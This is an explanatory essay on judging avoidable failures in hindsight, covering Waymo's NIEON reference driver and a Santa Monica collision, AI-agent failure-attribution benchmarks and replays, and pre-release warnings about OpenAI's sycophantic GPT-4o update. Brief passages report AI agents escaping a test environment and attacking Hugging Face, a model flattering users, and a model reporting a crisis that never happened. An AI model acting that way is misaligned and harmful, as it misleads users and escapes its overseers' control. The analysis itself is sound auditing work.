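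The reactive driver sees no danger until a collision is less than two seconds away at current speeds, which can be too late when the closing speed is high. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, two seconds is 40 m, but the driver needs about 49 m to react and brake. A driver who did nothing until the gap had shrunk to 40 m would crash even if the other car had cut in 60 m ahead. The simulations printed in the annex don't cover this case because they stop at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the top speed the original regulation allowed. A car at that speed can't close at 20 m/s even on a stationary car.

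The other version, the anticipating driver, starts braking gently before the danger is acute. If the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s and a car doing 20 m/s starts to move into its lane, the anticipating driver starts slowing if the gap is under about 110 m. This driver brakes at 4 m/s² if the gap is under about 71 m, and at up to 6 m/s² if it is under 20 m. The two versions therefore differ greatly on when a careful driver would act.

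*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compared both versions with real drivers. The researchers took 38 near-crashes in which a car cut in, all from a study that had recorded ordinary driving, and simulated what each version would have done. One version generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three of the 38.

The sample of near-crashes includes only people who avoided a collision. It leaves out people who braked too late in similar situations, which makes human drivers look better than they are. A reference driver that crashes where the people in the sample did not is therefore not necessarily too lenient to represent a careful driver. A fair test of the reference driver would include crashes as well as near-crashes.

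### Waymo's reference driver

The robotaxi company Waymo has built its own reference driver for city streets, called NIEON, for a driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes always on the conflict". According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), NIEON's response times come from a statistical model of human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. The response time is a constant plus an amount proportional to how long the danger takes to build up.

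Waymo tests its own system and NIEON in the same scenarios, in which another road user creates the danger, and compares how many collisions and injuries each would have. It can make the test stricter or more lenient by changing the constant, which it sets based on the level of risk it considers acceptable. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed. Reviewers can check whether the response times fit the data, but Waymo still decides how good a driver its system has to match.

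Waymo has also simulated how its system would have handled past fatal crashes, and Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) presents its comparisons with human driving as the next step after those simulations. The original driver failed in a fatal crash, so a replacement tends to look good even if it is no more skilled. Similarly, when a developer reruns an AI agent's failed tasks, the agent succeeds on many of them without any changes.

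Running NIEON through the same reconstructions largely solves this problem, because the reference driver gets the same second chance to avoid each crash as the automated system. The comparison doesn't show whether the automated system would crash in situations that people handle easily, because those situations never led to a fatal crash that could be reconstructed.

### A collision near a school

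At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the girl came out from behind a tall SUV, and the vehicle braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo's model estimated that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company called the difference a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

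NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives more detail. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had video from the vehicle and a school camera. The vehicle had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car on the side facing away from the Waymo vehicle, then ran across the road in front of the car she had left. She reported minor injuries. These findings, from March 2026, are preliminary and do not yet include a probable cause.

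If both drivers brake at 7.6 m/s², a contact speed of 14 mph instead of 6 mph means that the reference driver starts braking about 0.3 seconds later. The 14 mph figure is therefore sensitive to the response time Waymo chose. A reference driver a tenth of a second quicker would have hit the girl at about 12 mph. Attentive people differ in how fast they respond, so a range of contact speeds would describe them better than one number.

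The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation will examine whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" in these conditions, which concerns how it behaved before the girl appeared.

### When should the clock start?

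Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's comparison with NIEON measures how well a vehicle responds once it can see the danger, but not whether it should already have been driving more cautiously. A child running out between cars is a normal event outside a school at drop-off time. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

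A rough calculation supports his view that speed is important. The table assumes that the girl comes into view when the vehicle is at the same spot, that both drivers brake at 7.6 m/s², and that the reference driver takes one second to start braking. The top row contains Waymo's own figures.

| Speed before braking | Contact speed, Waymo vehicle | Contact speed, reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Under 6 mph | About 14 mph |
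| 15 mph | Stops in time | About 8 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The results for the Waymo vehicle do not depend on the exact braking rate. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would stop any vehicle that starts below √253, or about 15.9 mph. A person approaching at 13 mph would have avoided the collision despite reacting more slowly than Waymo's system, which hit the girl because it approached at 17 mph.

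The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. At 17 mph, the vehicle would have left that zone less than two seconds before the impact. The NTSB findings do not include its speed inside the zone. It could have legally left the zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports that investigators found no evidence of speeding.

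Waymo's defenders can reply that the vehicle was already 8 mph below the limit, and that hindsight makes a lower speed look obviously right. Once we know that a child ran out, 13 mph seems better than 17 and 10 seems better than 13, and the reasoning has no clear stopping point. It could fault the choice of route, or the decision to accept a passenger who was going to a school. A faster vehicle would also have missed the girl, by passing the gap before she reached it, but that would not make it safer driving. The auditor therefore has to ask what speed would have been best on average, over all the mornings when a child might or might not run out.

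Whether a driver should slow down near a school depends on how often children run out and how much time slowing down takes. Driving 100 m at 13 mph instead of 17 mph takes about four seconds longer. Suppose the higher speed leads to one extra collision with a child in every 100,000 trips past a school at drop-off time. Slowing down would then add about 110 hours of travel time across those trips for each child not struck. Most people would accept that delay, and probably one several times longer. If the rate were one in a billion, the case for slowing down would be much weaker.

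NHTSA has asked Waymo for some of the information needed to estimate the rate. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that this collision was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child. NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had driven through a school zone, which would show how many trips ended well. It also asked how the vehicles recognise school zones and groups of children, and requested video of the 30 seconds before each reported collision, far longer than NIEON's response time of about a second. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers, so outsiders can't yet calculate the rate.

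The comparison could also start earlier, with the reference driver's choice of speed. An investigator could measure how fast experienced drivers pass a similar queue of cars on ordinary school mornings, using footage recorded before anyone knew of a crash. If most of them drive at 12 mph, Waymo's comparison gave its reference driver an unrealistically high starting speed. If most drive at 20 mph, Koopman's careful driver is more careful than most real drivers, though that alone would not make 20 mph a sensible speed.

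The UN regulation deals with earlier choices partly through separate requirements. A system must adapt its speed to the conditions, keep a minimum distance from the car ahead, and show "anticipatory behaviour" when a critical situation could be about to develop. The pedestrian test covers only people who are in plain view and cross at no more than 5 km/h, so it excludes a child who runs out from behind a car.

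On the evidence so far, Koopman's objection refutes any claim that the collision was unavoidable, since driving modestly slower would probably have prevented it. But the objection doesn't establish that 17 mph was careless. To judge that, an auditor would need to know how risky such streets are at drop-off time and how careful drivers behave there.

### Systems without a braking distance

Regulators have relied less on fixed formulas as automated driving has spread beyond motorways. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The draft kept the familiar standard that a system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

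The new rules, which include UN Regulation No. 185, will require manufacturers to show that their systems are safe more through a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than through set tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, summarizes the rules in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. A new regulation does not take effect in countries that give notice that they disagree with it (United Nations, 2026).

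Outside driving, auditors rarely have even a formula to start from. People who disagree about the Santa Monica collision can agree on how far a car travels in a second and how quickly it can stop, which narrows their dispute to how fast a careful driver would have approached. No similar formula converts a newspaper article about an unhappy coalition into a probability that a bill will pass. Auditors can instead use how often bills passed in similar past cases, such as the three in four disputed bills in the earlier example, but people can argue about which cases are similar enough.

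The starting point matters just as much for these systems. Suppose an auditor gives a reference model the five articles that the forecasting model had opened, and it also puts the bill's chances at 90%. The forecasting model seems to have done nothing wrong. But if the reference model starts with only the question and a search tool, it may find the article about the coalition and answer 75%. The first comparison begins after the search, so it can't reveal a careless search, just as NIEON can't reveal a careless approach to a school.

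An auditor can run the reference driver from both starting points and report both results. The reference driver and the starting points should be fixed before the auditor learns the outcome. Someone other than the system's developer should decide how strict the standard is, because a small change can decide the verdict. In Santa Monica, a tenth of a second changed the contact speed by about 2 mph.

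## When an AI agent's run fails, which step was the avoidable mistake?

An agent's run can contain hundreds of steps, such as searching, opening a file or sending an email. *Failure attribution* means finding the step in a failed run that caused the failure, so that developers know what to fix. In the Santa Monica collision, people disagreed about whether to start the comparison when the girl appeared or when the vehicle chose its speed. In an agent's run, any step could be the starting point, but software can often return to an earlier step and continue with a different action.

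### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When and a definition that much later work uses. A mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, keeping all earlier steps the same and letting later steps adjust. A run can contain several decisive mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest, which we can call the *decisive error*.

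The definition assumes that the agent does everything right after the correction. Taken literally, it would count an early slip that the agent soon repaired as the decisive mistake, because a run without the slip and with perfect later steps would also succeed. People who label runs are therefore told to skip repaired slips, which are common. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people mark the errors in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or nearly eight per run, of which 50 were decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331, and another 7% had no effect.

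### A decisive step can be a sensible choice

Suppose an agent has to report how many people a company employs. It finds two business directories that look equally reliable but give different figures, and it reports the first directory's figure, which turns out to be wrong. That choice is decisive, because the run would have succeeded if the agent had picked the second directory. But the agent had seen no evidence favouring the second directory.

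To find out whether the choice was an avoidable error, we have to consider every situation the agent might have been in, given what it had seen. Let h be everything it had seen, and let S(a | h) be the chance of success after action a, averaged over the situations consistent with h and weighted by how likely each one was. The avoidable part of choosing a is

max_b S(b | h) − S(a | h),

where b ranges over the available actions. It is zero if no other action had a better chance.

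Suppose the auditor returns to the moment of choice and replays each option 100 times. The run succeeds 70 times with the second directory. It succeeds 20 times with the first, because the agent sometimes notices the wrong figure later. The gap is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. But the second directory was right in all 200 replays, as it was in the original run. If the first had been right, we would expect the two success rates to swap. The table averages over both possibilities.

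| What the agent had seen | Chance that the second directory was right | Success with the first | Success with the second | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to separate the two | 50% | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
| The first directory's page was two years old | 80% | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| The company's own report matched the second | 100% | 20% | 70% | 50 points |

The replay counts are the same in every row, so the auditor can't use them to tell which row applies. The auditor has to estimate the chances separately, for instance by checking how often the older of two conflicting pages was right in other cases. In a simulated environment, the auditor can create versions of the task that match everything the agent had seen but differ in which directory is right, and replay the choice in each.

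The agent could also have looked for a third source. If doing so leads to success 65% of the time whichever directory is right, the agent's mistake was guessing instead of checking, and the avoidable part in the top row is 20 points, minus an allowance for the effort of searching.

An auditor who tries many alternatives should replay the best one again before trusting it, because luck may explain much of its first results.

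Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, already compare actions in a similar way. An action's *advantage* is its expected total reward minus the average for the actions the trained model would take in the same situation. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) define the situation as everything the model has read and written so far, so the measure uses only what the model had seen. They point out that estimating the advantage through repeated runs is often impossible because agents take actions that can't be undone, such as sending emails and deleting files. They prove that, for an optimally trained model, the advantage can be calculated from how much training changed the action's probability. Real training is not optimal, though, and if it taught a model a bad habit, this calculation would probably rate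 the habit highly.

### What replays have found

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replays to test how well models can diagnose failures. Small agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop. For each of 62 failed runs, a model chose one step and one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restored the state before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also replayed the agent's own action from the same step five times, then subtracted the placebo's success rate from the correction's.

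As a placebo, Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and changed nothing, and the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, many useless corrections would have seemed to work. The highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate 51.3 points above the placebo, but no two models showed a statistically clear difference after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

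In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about refunds. Nine models corrected the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five replays, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models instead changed step 34, making the agent look up an order. It then succeeded in three of five replays, compared with none for the placebo. The mistake would be step 34 if we blame the earliest effective step, but step 43 if we blame the step with the largest effect. Five replays are too few to be confident that the change at step 34 helped.

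These models had the full record of the run, including its failure, so their corrections could use an order number or an amount that the agent found only later. Canale and Soulis also ran a test without this advantage, in which a supervising model followed each run as it happened and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the success rate on the failing runs by 45.5 points, almost as much as with the full record (47.1). GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by only 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 with the full record.

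If a supervisor who sees only what the agent had seen can prevent a failure, the agent could probably have avoided it too. The supervisor also has to leave good runs alone, because one that always intervenes could prevent failures without recognising any mistakes. As supervisors, Gemini intervened in 2 of 25 runs that were heading for success, and GPT-6 Luna in 8. These results probably overstate how many failures are avoidable in general, because Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts, which excluded many failures caused by bad luck.

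Replaying a run can reliably show which step caused a failure only if the replay restores the original state accurately. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a log can't separate a cause of failure from something else that happened in the same run. They say researchers should rerun the task with the suspected cause changed, and measure how closely a restored run matches the original. In their test, they saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved states left out the position of the random-number generator. The final result of the task never changed, so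 checking outcomes alone would have missed the problem.

Exact replay helps check that the restoration works, but an ex ante audit also needs replays with fresh randomness, because the agent couldn't know which tool would fail. Repeating the same failure every time would favour whichever alternative happened to avoid it.

Some failures have no decisive step that a replay can confirm. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and that the share ranged from 0% to 87.4% across benchmarks. On benchmarks where the share is low, the labelled step is nearly always the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step scores well even though it ignores the content of the run. An auditor should therefore be free to answer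 that no single step was to blame.

### How often models find the labelled step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents answering real-world questions. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive errors. Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having GPT-4o find those errors, with and without giving it the correct answer to the question. The table shows how often it named the exact step. Runs by the algorithm-built teams had at most ten steps, while runs by the hand-built team had up to 130.

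| Method | Algorithm-built, answer shown | Algorithm-built, not shown | Hand-built, answer shown | Hand-built, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeatedly halving the log | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Without the answer, all three methods did worse than chance on the shorter runs. Zhang and colleagues write that showing the answer helped in every case, but their table contains two exceptions and a tie. The answer can help a model find where a run went wrong. But the agent never had it, so a model that matches more labels with the answer isn't necessarily better at judging what the agent should have known.

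By late 2026, the best methods were right about half the time on the same benchmark. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how later steps used information from earlier ones, then asks a model to choose among the suspicious steps. With GLM-5.2, this method found 52.7% of the labelled steps, compared with 17.9% when the same model just read the whole log. *CatchBench* (2026) reports 45.2% for GPT-5.5 on its own set of runs, and newer models still missed about half.

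In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached 47.6% on the algorithm-built teams and 34.5% on the hand-built one without using the correct answer. Their method measures the internal activity of a small model as it reads the run. It also corrects for "downstream contamination", their term for consequences that look worse than the mistake that caused them. For example, one wrong click may lead to a string of error messages and failed retries.

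Deng and colleagues' method scored much higher, 80.3%, on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted an error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they knew where each error was. But GLM-5.2 found 69.7% of these errors just by reading the whole log, so inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

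### Could the agent have known?

The newer methods by Deng and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues both take into account what the agent could have done at the time. Deng and colleagues check whether a correct alternative was feasible at that step. This rules out blaming an agent for not using a tool it lacked, but it would still allow blame for picking the wrong directory, since the agent could have picked the other one.

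Qi and colleagues come closer to identifying avoidable errors. When looking for errors, their method shows the model only the run up to the step in question and checks whether evidence against the agent's choice was already visible. If not, it moves the error to a later step where the agent persisted despite such evidence, or treats the choice as reasonable exploration. The final instructions favour the first step where the agent had "enough reasonable information to proceed correctly". By then, however, the model has seen the whole run, including its failure, which may affect what it counts as enough. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with maps, also separates what the agent observed from other evidence.

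In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, an airline customer wanted an upgrade for no more than $200. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although its instructions required all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. The agent could have avoided this error because it had the rule from the start. A long series of failed payments followed. In a similar case from Deng and colleagues, one agent retrieved a table of film rankings, and a second agent overlooked a film in the table when comparing two rankings.

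The accuracy figures don't measure how well either method recognises avoidable errors, because researchers score both methods against labels for decisive errors. If a labeller blamed the unlucky choice of directory, a method that did not flag it would lose a point. Qi and colleagues reduce this problem in their own benchmark by asking labellers to identify an explicit mistake, such as breaking an instruction or contradicting something the agent had already seen.

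An auditor can test more directly whether the agent could have known better by showing several fresh sessions of a comparable model the record of the run up to the disputed step and asking each for the next action. If nine in ten choose the better action, the agent probably had enough information. If they split evenly between the two directories, it probably didn't, unless the models share a blind spot.

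### When labellers disagree

The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports agreement of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

Qi and colleagues report agreement between labellers on the decisive step of 0.91 for customer-service runs and 0.67 for much longer coding runs. The coding figure excludes 24 of the 110 runs initially labelled, because no two of the three labellers chose the same step. The labellers also saw details of the failure and suggestions from three AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's suggestions matched the final labels in 77% of the customer-service runs. The models' suggestions may have made the labellers agree more than they would have on their own.

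Careful labellers can disagree for good reasons. *DoVer* (2025) describes runs in which an agent tries one approach, fails, starts again and fails for a different reason, so no single step is obviously to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that experts may disagree about the right strategy, so its dataset keeps several experts' judgments and what each thought the agent should have done. This is more useful to an auditor than a majority label, because a step that all the experts blame is a stronger candidate for an avoidable error than one that two of three blame.

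### Successful runs and silent failures

Who&When contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often the same mistakes occur in successful ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of AI teams in which agents often failed to check results even in runs that succeeded. Who&When Pro inserts errors into successful runs but leaves out the runs in which the agent recovered. An auditor would need those runs to judge how dangerous a mistake is. If agents recover from 95 of 100 wrong clicks, a wrong click is decisive in the other five runs, but avoiding one would raise the chance of success by only about 5 percentage points.

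Other failures are missing because nobody noticed them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts traditional programs that report an error at the point of failure with agents, which can carry on and deliver a wrong result without reporting an error.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system over eight weeks. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In one, error messages got into the notes that a model summarised each night, and the model confidently reported a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened. The system had more than 4,000 automatic tests, but people reading its output discovered about 70% of the failures. Wu's list can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest may have lasted well over 60 days.

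For 15 of the incidents, Wu also examined whether the system's governance checks already in place could have caught them. The checks could not have fully caught any of the 15, and in 12 they didn't cover the kind of problem that occurred. This doesn't show that the failures were unavoidable, because Wu studied only failures that had already got past the automatic checks.

Logs can also misrepresent what an agent or investigator saw. During the 60-day backup failure, the operating system blocked several diagnostic tools from reading the disk, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. An auditor reconstructing what information an agent had needs to know whether a search that returned nothing had access to the data, because the agent may have had no way to tell.

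An auditor can estimate how many failures are missing from the log by checking a random sample of apparently successful runs. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and the log lists 40 failures. If the auditor checks 100 of the other 960 and finds that five actually failed, there are probably about 48 unlogged failures, more than the 40 in the log. Because this estimate is based on only five failures, the true number could be anywhere from about 16 to 108.

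## What evidence from before the outcome shows that a failure could have been foreseen?

Emails, test reports and forecasts written before a failure can show what somebody could conclude at the time, because the people who wrote them, unlike an auditor replaying the failed run, didn't know the outcome. But the auditor still knows the outcome when choosing which records to read, and a large company's files probably contain a warning about almost anything that could go wrong.

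### Ranking the records

Suppose a forecasting company sold its clients the 90% forecast about the parliamentary bill. The table lists five kinds of record that an auditor might find from before the bill failed, with the strongest evidence first.

| Record | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Specific warning | An analyst writes that the model ignores coalition disputes and that this bill deserves 70% | Somebody reached a more cautious forecast with the same information |
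| Failed test | In February, the model gave disputed bills 90% on average, but only 75% passed | The fault existed and the company could measure it |
| Earlier similar incident | In January, the model overlooked a dispute and the bill failed | The company knew that this could happen |
| The system's own doubt | The model's notes mention "some tension in the coalition" | The model had seen the information |
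| General statement | The terms of service warn that forecasts can be wrong | Almost nothing |

This ranking is only a rule of thumb. A record is good evidence if records like it come before failures much more often than before successes. The terms of service come before both equally often, and so may the model's notes if the model mentions political tension in every forecast. Even the analyst's warning is weak evidence if the company employs 50 analysts and one of them objects to everything, because there will then be a warning on file whenever a forecast fails. The auditor should check how many of that analyst's other warnings came true.

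In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's computer systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI that was reported in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues partly that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but those warnings were general. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. If the state can prove this, it is much stronger evidence that the attack could have been foreseen.

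The complaint adds that similar attacks have become known since July, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, before the July attack are relevant to whether it was foreseeable.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

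OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. OpenAI trains models by rewarding good responses, and for this update it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

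Before OpenAI released the update, the model generally did well on test questions, including those about its behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but the checks before release did not include a test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

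*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a different picture, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If they are right, the testers gave a specific warning, not just a vague one. The employees spoke after the outcome, which may have distorted their memories, but an auditor with access could check their account against the dated Slack messages.

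Other records are less specific. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. These emails are evidence of a similar problem in an earlier version. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, she had tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some of its answers contained disturbing, detailed guidance. Those results were a specific warning about that model, but they were little evidence of whether this update would flatter people.

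The good A/B result should have counted for very little against the testers' concern. Passing a test is evidence against a fault only if a model with that fault would probably have failed. Users often like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in a test of what users like.

### How often did the testers worry about good releases?

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over its expert testers. This may be right, but to judge it we would need to know how often the testers also felt that something was off before releases that went well. OpenAI doesn't report that number in either of its accounts. The company had made only five major updates of this kind since May 2024, so even complete records would be a small sample.

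Successful releases are also hard to identify. OpenAI replaced the April version with one from late March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman had described "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, as too sycophantic. An auditor relying on public complaints might have counted the March release as a success.

Investigators may obtain some of the missing records. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general have demanded OpenAI's documents on sycophancy, among other subjects. To learn how reliable the testers were, investigators would also need the testers' notes on other releases, including worries about problems that never occurred.

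### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined this problem in a 1962 study of Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. The warnings look overwhelming when listed together. According to a summary by the Hoover Institution, Washington learned on 3 December that Japanese diplomats had orders to destroy their codes. On 6 December, the FBI saw staff at the Japanese consulate in Honolulu burning papers.

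Wohlstetter called such clues *signals*, and the irrelevant or misleading information around them *noise*. In a passage assigned to students at the University of North Carolina, she writes that a signal is clear after the event because we know which disaster it pointed to, but beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Stanford University Press's description of her book, *Pearl Harbor*, mentions other signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Agencies also held different pieces of the evidence, and secrecy kept some from sharing what they had. The Hoover Institution adds that earlier false alarms had made officials less sensitive to warnings.

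A warning's value therefore depends on its *false-alarm rate*, which is how often it occurs when nothing bad follows. Suppose a company releases 100 updates and 10 turn out badly. Its testers had felt uneasy about 8 of those 10. The table shows what their unease would mean, depending on how many of the 90 good updates had also worried them.

| Good updates that worried the testers | Chance of a bad result after unease | Chance of a bad result without unease |
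|---|---|---|
| 2 of 90 | 80% | 2% |
| 18 of 90 | 31% | 3% |
| 72 of 90 | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the testers' unease doesn't help predict failure, because updates that worried them fail no more often than the rest. An auditor who reads only about the ten failures can't tell the rows apart, because the testers were uneasy about eight of the ten in every row.

### When a small risk is worth acting on

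There may have been good reason to guard against a failure even if it was unlikely. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models what an American analyst could have concluded in the days before Pearl Harbor. The model's starting probabilities, based on documents from 1941, were 9.5% that Japan's aircraft carriers would attack Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, and 85.5% that they would attack Manila Bay in the Philippines.

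After 26 November, American listening stations picked up no more radio signals from the Japanese carriers. Naval intelligence took the silence to mean that they were in home waters. In the model, each half-day of silence makes it slightly more likely that the carriers are on their way to Hawaii. But on 6 December, the day before the attack, the model's estimate of the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was still only 2.5%.

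The model nevertheless recommends an alert from 2 December, because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that an attack without warning would cost 100,000 times as much as an alert. If we simply compare the costs, an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack it could prevent is above 1 in 100,000. If the attack cost only 100 times as much, the threshold would be 1%. On 5 December, the model's estimate of the chance of an attack in the next four days was about half that.

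Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how commanders in 1941 weighed these costs, so they relied on their own sense of history. Because they knew how damaging the attack had been, hindsight may have influenced the costs they chose, even though the probabilities stayed low. The model also assigns a fixed cost to each alert, which leaves out how repeated false alarms weaken later warnings.

OpenAI described its choice about the GPT-4o update as whether to withhold it based only on the testers' impressions, but it could also have delayed the release for a few days to test for sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. A short delay could have been worthwhile even if the testers' worries usually proved unfounded.

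Hindsight can affect this argument too, because we know which missing test would have helped. OpenAI may have lacked tests for dozens of other faults, and testing for all of them would have taken much longer. But OpenAI had reasons to prioritize a sycophancy test before the release, since its own guidelines warned against sycophancy and the update rewarded the model for winning users' approval. Together with Anthropic's existing test, these facts make a fairly strong case that the error was avoidable, and they don't depend on how users later reacted.

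### Logging predictions and expected failures

Developers can create better evidence by writing down predictions before each release. Every tester could estimate the chance that the company will withdraw the update within 30 days and give reasons. The company should save these answers where nobody can edit them, together with its decision and the arguments for it. An auditor could then count how often the company withdrew updates that testers had given a 20% chance of withdrawal.

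A company that makes five major updates a year would need many years to learn much from withdrawals alone, so testers could also answer narrower questions, such as whether the new model will praise more than 5% of the bad business plans in a fixed set. Twenty such questions per update would give 100 predictions a year from each tester, although answers about the same update may be right or wrong together.

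Staff who expect an audit may warn about everything to protect themselves. Scoring their predictions for the successful releases too discourages this.

Engineers using *failure mode and effects analysis* also list the ways each part of a system could fail and rate how likely, harmful and hard to detect each failure would be. These lists have the advantage of predating the outcome, unlike the checklists in the merger study, which a model compiled later. But a long list without probabilities makes almost any failure look foreseen. If a list contains 200 failures that each have a 1% chance, about two of them should happen. The auditor will find both on the list, although the engineers had no reason to expect those two more than the other 198.

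### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *pre-mortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's staff could have imagined withdrawing it within a week and explained what had gone wrong. People find it easy to explain outcomes they already know, and a pre-mortem uses this tendency while the team can still change the plan.

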